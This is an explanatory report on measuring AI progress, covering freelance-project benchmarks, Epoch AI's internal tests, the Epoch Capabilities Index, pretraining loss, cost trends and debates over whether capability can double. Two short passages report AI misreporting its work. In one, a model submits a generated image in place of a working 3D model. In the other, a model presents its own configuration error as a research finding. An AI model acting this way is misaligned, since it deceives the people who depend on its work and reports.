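The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete projects from the freelance market. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the freelancer receives only a voice recording and has to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company to go with it.

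Reviewers compare the model's files with those the professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as at least as good. Three reviewers judge each project, and the majority decides. Agreement between reviewers is 94.4%. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

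The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months, doubling about every three months. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 84.2%, and at that pace it would take about three years to halve. The workers' ratings show the same contrast because their curve is flat, whereas here it arises because the success rate started close to zero.

The three-month figure is only a rough measure of the models' progress. It starts from just six successful projects out of 240, so a few more or fewer would change it considerably. The test conditions also became more generous. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and every agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A separate AI critic also reviewed each draft and sent it back for changes. The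 older models did not get all of these advantages.

In the launch results, poor quality was the most common reason for failure. It affected 45.6% of failed projects, including some with childlike drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos that stopped too early. Some later failures were harder to spot. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its actual 3D model was malformed.

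The bathroom project also shows why the judges are people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to pass about 3% of earlier models' projects, as the human reviewers had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figures. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but a growth rate based on its results would have been far too high. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with one another.

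On this benchmark, success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer, so a time horizon would be meaningless. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art or coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. This matches the flat curve in the workers' ratings, even though the projects required real files and had a much stricter standard. It suggests that the short written assignments are not the only reason for that flat curve.

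### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, published in October. In an earlier, smaller attempt, senior researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed at every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

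Epoch graded each result with a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch considers a task ready for automation only at 100%, so all of the work would still have needed revision or been unusable.

The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same assignment made a simple one.

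Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work in analysing a data centre, a lower standard than Epoch expects of its staff.

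Two rounds a month apart cannot establish a growth rate. The average can also understate progress, because removing tasks that AI does well makes the remaining test harder. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A level score could therefore still mean that AI was taking over more of the work.

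A model that averages 82% may also complete few tasks in full. If a task has eight requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all eight 20% of the time. With a 65% chance, it does so only 3% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the gap between partial and complete success is also this wide in practice. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of requirements of any model on AA-Briefcase, a test with thousands of disorganised input files, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

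### Why the scores differ

The table sets out the latest result from each test and what a model had to do to achieve it.

| Test | What counts as success | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | A worker would use a short written answer unchanged | Just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks, models of late 2025 |
| GDPval | Experts prefer the model's version to a professional's | Models ahead of the professionals soon after the 2025 release |
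| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept a whole project as at least as good as a professional's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Epoch AI | Share of an employee's requirements met | 82%, Claude Fable 5.2, with no task fully up to standard |

The required standard explains part of the spread. In the workers' ratings, raising the required score from 7 to 9 lowers the success rate from 60% to 27% for the same answers. The type of work seems to matter even more. About half of the written answers scored at least 8, which means they matched an average worker's, and that is fairly close to the RLI's standard. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed only 1.7% of the RLI's projects. Many of those freelance projects required a model to operate design software and keep several files consistent, while the written answers needed only text.

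The choice of tasks affects the results too. Mertens and colleagues started with work that AI was likely to help with. The RLI's projects came from a freelance market with a lot of visual and audio work, which is difficult for language models. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, and success at them depends partly on knowing how that organisation likes things done.

The choice of tasks can even change which model comes first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2, the opposite of Epoch's ranking. Its benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues criticised GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect the value of frontier models to be concentrated in a few demanding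 fields. Focusing on those fields is reasonable for comparing the best models, but a growth rate measured there would be a poor guide to progress on the tasks of secretaries, teachers and care workers, which make up much of the O\*NET list.

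## Benchmark indexes, prediction error and cost

Estimating a growth rate for AI in general requires a measure that covers many kinds of task and remains useful longer than any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at such a measure. According to Epoch AI, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Most models have taken only some of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first version of the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Old models took tests that are now too easy, and new models take tests on which the old ones would have scored zero. The method links these tests through models that have taken several of them.

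Epoch AI relates each score to three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D).

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 90% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. The odds for 90% are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. Dividing by the slope puts the model's capability about 22 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty. A score of 50% means the model's capability equals the harder benchmark's difficulty, so that benchmark is about 22 points more difficult than the easier one. If an older model scored 50% on the easier benchmark and was never tested on the harder one,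 its capability is about 22 points below the newer model's, and the formula predicts that it would score 10% on the harder benchmark.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable the model is.

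The slopes differ a great deal. WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but these are the scores that Epoch AI's formula predicts:

| ECI score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 150 on the index has a predicted ARC-AGI score of 72%, because 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966 and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) ≈ 0.72. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML, so a modest gain on the index can produce a large jump in ARC-AGI scores.

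### Why the index has no doubling time

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, therefore leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The data cannot determine where zero is or how large a point should be, so Epoch AI has to choose. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other score.

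Ho and colleagues instead set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The next table compares their scale with the current index and with that index shifted down by 100 points.

| Model | Scale of Ho and colleagues | Current ECI | ECI minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 126.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 30 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 150 | 50 |
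| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 could thus be 1.2, 1.7 or 1.9 times as capable as GPT-4, depending on an arbitrary choice. For the same reason, Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 does not represent twice the capability of a score of 87. On the lower version of the index, those scores would be 74 and −13.

On any one benchmark, a gain in ECI points multiplies the odds of success by e^(α × gain), where α depends on the benchmark. The best ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. On WeirdML, that gain multiplies the odds by about 3 each year, so they double every 7.4 months. On ARC-AGI, the same gain multiplies the odds by about 19, so they double every 2.8 months.

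The index can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had also measured and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

Their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The best score on their scale was rising by 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into 7.6-fold yearly growth in the horizon, or a doubling about every four months. The same progress therefore looks linear on the capability scale but exponential when measured by the length of the software tasks.

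### The faster trend since 2024

The index has no doubling time, but it can show whether progress has sped up, because a change in a line's slope does not depend on where zero is. Epoch AI picked out the 17 models that had set a record among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

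The 90% confidence intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

With so few points, a bend can easily appear by chance. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated histories with a constant rate of progress, and it still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. Epoch AI's first analysis also compared the bent line only with a straight line, so it could not rule out a gradual acceleration.

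Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) was a stricter test. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of WeirdML results. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each of these four measures. Three were a single straight line, a line with an optional bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards at different rates, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

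A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data that they had not used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, then measured its error in predicting the scores of models released in the next six months. They then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. They also removed individual results to check whether this changed which curve did best.

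Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The jump may explain why the first analysis placed the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not show a jump. The steeper line had to start early to reach the new models' scores by their release.

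WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted progress on it best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models, so an acceleration would also be hard to detect. Progress was still fast, with the time horizons calculated from WeirdML doubling about every five months.

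Epoch AI cautioned that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. FrontierMath also contributes to both the mathematics index and the ECI, so the three measures are not fully independent evidence of acceleration.

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI trend and found that record-setting reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The record was then 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. If the trend had continued, the best score in mid-November would have been about 168, with a 90% prediction interval reaching about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, right at the upper limit. This could be the start of a faster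 trend or just one unusually strong model, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index.

The trend in record scores can also hide differences between companies. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models kept to their earlier pace until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. These rates are calculated from three models' scores, and the score for Claude 2 could be off by several points.

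If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Anthropic's recent pace, which METR has also estimated, would then be a delayed version of the 2024 change. The alternative is that AI has begun to speed up AI development. Further acceleration would be more likely in that case, because a company can adopt a new training method only once.

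### One general factor and jagged abilities

A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues found that this is largely true. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, a model's capability score explained 71% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 40 results it explained 81%. The true percentages are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers estimated the capability scores from the same results.

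Some of the prediction error follows a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data with principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in a table of scores. Ho and colleagues reported that two dimensions explained most of the variation in his analysis. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

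*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined whether 56 capability and safety benchmarks measure what their names suggest. One test takes two benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept and checks whether estimating one shared ability from both improves predictions for individual questions. If it does not, the shared label is doubtful. The study also cites earlier work in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. A set of benchmarks with different names can therefore measure fewer separate abilities than it appears to.

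*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the assumption of a single ability never quite holds, even for one test, because several abilities affect any result, as do settings such as the amount of randomness in a model's answers.

Comparing models released years apart also makes the general factor look stronger. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model on almost every benchmark, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them in the same order. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Comparing models of the same age is a harder test of the general factor. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had similar ECI scores but were far apart in Epoch AI's test on its own work.

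Even a perfect general factor would be compatible with jaggedness. Consider three models and two tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 15% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 20% |
| Typical person | 20% | 95% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, so a single number describes their differences perfectly. But all three models are extremely uneven compared with a person. The general factor concerns the differences between models (C in the ECI formula), while jaggedness concerns the difficulty of each task (D) and whether the tasks that are hard for models are also hard for people. The index contains no information about that comparison because Epoch AI estimates difficulty only from models' scores.

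As the three models improve, their scores on both tests rise. The general factor stays just as strong, and scores on Test B remain far below the human level for a long time. A rising ECI therefore isn't evidence that models are becoming less jagged.

### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks need constant replacement, so some researchers prefer a quantity that companies can measure in the same way for years. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss is the average size of their prediction error:

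loss = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN).

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but predicting every word perfectly is impossible in practice. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

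*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, reports OpenAI's measurements of its models' prediction error. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that prediction is the source of a model's intelligence and that later techniques mostly put it to use. Prediction is equivalent to compression because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its internal software, which it had kept out of their training.

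The table gives some values from the post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts the loss into the typical probability of the right token, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
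| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The differences in loss look small compared with the large differences in what the models can do. Predicting the next piece of code slightly better can depend on understanding the whole program, but the loss does not indicate which new abilities will come with an improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

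Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to the record in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The probability of the right token (last column) grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

That does not mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153 and time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training, above all the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

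Loss leaves out those gains by design, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing the company's own loss record, which also shows a decline. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

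Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, to estimate how much progress is not reflected in lower loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the yearly pace of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the recent progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov was unsure whether the same share applies to the leading companies' private models.

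The sevenfold change may look larger than it was, partly because the early rate is an average over very different periods. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared about a year apart, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. The recent pace is only about twice that. The long flat stretch after GPT-4 stands out in the record as much as the steep fall in 2026.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offered an explanation for that shape in *gw's Shortform*. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power available. On this account, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should slow down once the backlog is used up. gw did not claim to have proved this but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

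The flat stretch may also come partly from the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, which divides text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz reported a concern that OpenAI's figures might not correct for this change. If a tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a model that compresses the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token, enough to turn 0.91 into 1.01. This could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

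The loss record and the ECI therefore changed pace at different times. The ECI sped up in 2024, while the loss was flat, and stayed close to its straight trend in the first half of 2026, while the loss fell steeply. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model that predicts better but uses long reasoning less effectively might not score much higher on benchmarks. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

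### Falling cost and growing efficiency

The largest growth rates often come from measures of cost. Roodman estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year, which is faster than nearly all the growth in time horizons. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two years. But the score is held fixed, so the estimate describes how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper.

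Epoch AI's data include an example of the difference between making an existing level of ability cheaper and raising the highest level. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest ECI score of any model, 136.6. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that people can run on their own computers, which scored 136.8. A level of ability that had been the best available was now close to free. Two days later, OpenAI raised the highest level with GPT-5, which scored 150.

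Efficiency in training works in a similar way. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to a given capability. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability on their own scale, F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), because models in one family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

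The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The three families gave yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range ran from 1 (no gain) to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which the researchers did not have enough data to check.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured efficiency more directly, but on a small scale. They trained models using different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slightly slower than doubling every year and far below the sixfold estimate. Their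 largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs, and they could test only methods that companies had published.

Mollick's claim that capabilities double every 5 to 14 months came from an estimate of this kind. The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a halving time of 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range expressed uncertainty about a single rate of efficiency gain, but Mollick's article presented it as a rate of growth in what AI can do.

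In the formula of Ho and colleagues, halving the computation needed for a given capability has the same effect as doubling the computation available for training. With k at 0.168, a doubling adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units of capability, which is roughly 3 points on the current ECI. A year's sixfold efficiency gain adds about 7 points. That is only about half the yearly rise Ho and colleagues measured, and most of the rest came from larger training runs.

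Lower costs can still lead to greater ability if someone spends the savings on it. A developer can train a larger model for the same money, and a user can run a cheap model many times. After a 13-fold fall in price, a user can make 13 attempts for the price of one. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of the 13 will succeed 75% of the time. But the user has to recognise the success, which is easy for a program with tests and difficult for a research plan. More attempts also do not help with tasks that a model fails every time, as GPT-5 did with many tasks near its time horizon.

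## Whether a capability can double

The ECI rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, although both reflect largely the same progress. Deciding which chart shows that progress more accurately requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires that zero on the scale mean no capability at all.

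### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens published a classification of scales that researchers now apply to AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains the classification using temperature.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Sorting three rooms into cold, warm and hot does not show which gap is larger. An interval scale also has equal steps, so differences can be compared. A rise from 20 to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. The ratio between two temperatures changes in the conversion, because 20°C and 10°C become 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is not twice 50. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

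| Scale | What one can change without losing information | A claim about progress that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | The zero and the size of the unit | Progress was twice as fast this year as last year |
| Ratio | The size of the unit | The quantity doubles every year |

Exam marks can belong to more than one of these types. If one pupil answers six of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, the first has 50% more correct answers, which is a true ratio. But if the teacher adds ten easy questions that both pupils get right, the marks become 16 and 14, and the lead shrinks to 14%, although neither pupil's ability has changed. As a measure of mathematical ability, the marks do little more than rank the pupils.

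Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down also depend on the scale. The next table shows four successive models on three scales that rank them in the same order.

| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Progress appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | speeding up |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | steady |
| Square root of that logarithm | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | slowing down |

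### The case against a scale of capability

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that every existing measure of AI capability fails these requirements. His essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), distinguishes two inferences that people usually make together. The first is from a test score to the ability the test measures, and the second is from that ability to what people care about. Both are sound for running speed, so someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballing ability has no such scale, even though most fans could rank a great player, an average professional and a child.

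His first premise is that benchmarks rank models but do not measure the gaps between them. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from METR's tasks. Before September 2024, success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year, and afterwards it rose by 37. On tasks shorter than a minute, the yearly gain fell from 10 points to about zero. A formula with a single ability that rises over time predicted similar gains for the later period, 39 points on the longer tasks and 2 on the shorter ones. The short tasks had run out of room for improvement, so the figures need not mean that progress moved from easy tasks to hard ones.

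The second premise concerns the ECI, which is meant to avoid such ceilings. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly twice as much capability as going from 27% to 50%. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would take less than half as much capability as the second. The data hardly favor either shape. In a comparison by Ho and colleagues that Lewis cites, the two shapes explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

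Lewis considers the choice between these two curves fairly minor, because the overall rise looks similar with either. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If the shapes can differ, the scores determine only the order of the models. On Ho and colleagues' index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier step more impressive.

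Ratios do have a meaning in a special case. The formula behind chess ratings gives each player a strength, and doubling that strength doubles the player's odds of winning against every opponent. Similarly, if all the questions in a test have the same slope, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that some researchers therefore accept statements such as "twice the odds", while others reply that stretching the underlying scale in any way that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. Epoch AI's benchmarks have very different slopes, so the special case does not apply to the ECI. Lewis adds that even a perfect scale of this kind would measure success at answering mathematics questions, which is not quite the same as being good at mathematics.

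### Why time horizons grow exponentially

Lewis's third premise is that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes. The horizon about doubles with each additional 6 percentage points.

The range of the tasks explains the size of that figure. They take humans from about one second to about 30 hours (108,000 seconds), a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model completed every task below its horizon and none above it, each doubling of the horizon would add 1/16.7 of the tasks, or 6 percentage points. Real success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, but moving a gradual curve along an even spread of tasks adds the same amount, except near the ends. A doubling every 131 days is therefore about the same as a steady gain of 17 percentage points a year.

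In 2025, *How to game the METR plot* reproduced METR's exponential trend using only each model's overall success rate, the lengths of the tasks and a constant slope, without data on which tasks a model had solved.

The time horizon is still more than an arbitrary relabelling of the score. If METR added many one-hour tasks, raw scores would change a lot, but the fitted horizons would change much less, because METR would still know how long each task takes a person. Lewis agrees that the close fit between success and the logarithm of human time is a discovery about the tasks, not something true by definition.

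His fourth premise offers an explanation for that fit. The time people need for a task, he suggests, itself grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability of the person).

Lewis argues that a more able person needs a constant fraction of the time a less able person does. He cites psychological research in which people's response times differ by multiples, and the large difference in how long METR's own programmers and its contractors took on the same repair jobs. If a model's ability rises in equal steps along the difficulty scale, then under the formula each step multiplies its time horizon by the same factor. The exponential growth would then come from how people slow down on hard tasks, while the models themselves improved steadily.

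Some of the evidence from AI systems is consistent with this. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that the difficulty of tasks for models, estimated from the models' own results, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian found such a line for most of METR's range, though not between 2 and 30 minutes. But these studies measure difficulty on a scale that already assumes a logistic curve, so the straight line cannot prove that equal steps in difficulty are equal steps in capability. Lewis does not claim to prove this, and treats the choice between the exponential and the straight-line version as partly a matter of taste.

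### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis argues against taking the exponential version literally by comparing two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes in the data he used, slightly below the 320 minutes that METR first reported for the larger suite. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added 426 minutes' worth of capability, more than the 293 minutes' worth from all earlier work on AI.

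The example depends on an uncertain measurement. With METR's rough correction for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6 falls to 458 minutes, only 165 more than the earlier model's 293. On the 80% horizon, by Lewis's own calculation, the gain was 40% as large as all previous growth. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair of models. When a quantity doubles steadily, each doubling adds as much as the previous total, so any period slightly longer than the doubling time contains more growth than all earlier history.

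That is not absurd in itself. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, half of it is less than seven months old, yet people still accept computing capacity as a measure. The example is persuasive because most people would not call Opus 4.6 more than twice as capable as its predecessor, so it is an argument about what they mean by "capability".

Lewis considers the reply that intuition may be wrong. People hear loudness roughly as the logarithm of a sound's power, so doubling the power seems like a modest increase, and they may perceive ability in a similar way. He answers that the same reasoning would have to apply to human ability. A child who went from multiplication tables to a doctorate would have become better at mathematics by many factors of ten, and an AI model could be 1,000 times better than an average person while remaining far below the best experts. Such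 a scale is consistent, but it is far from what most people mean by "better at mathematics".

### Did the tests change in 2024?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024. Lewis suggests that a change in the test material may have affected both, so one measure may not confirm the other.

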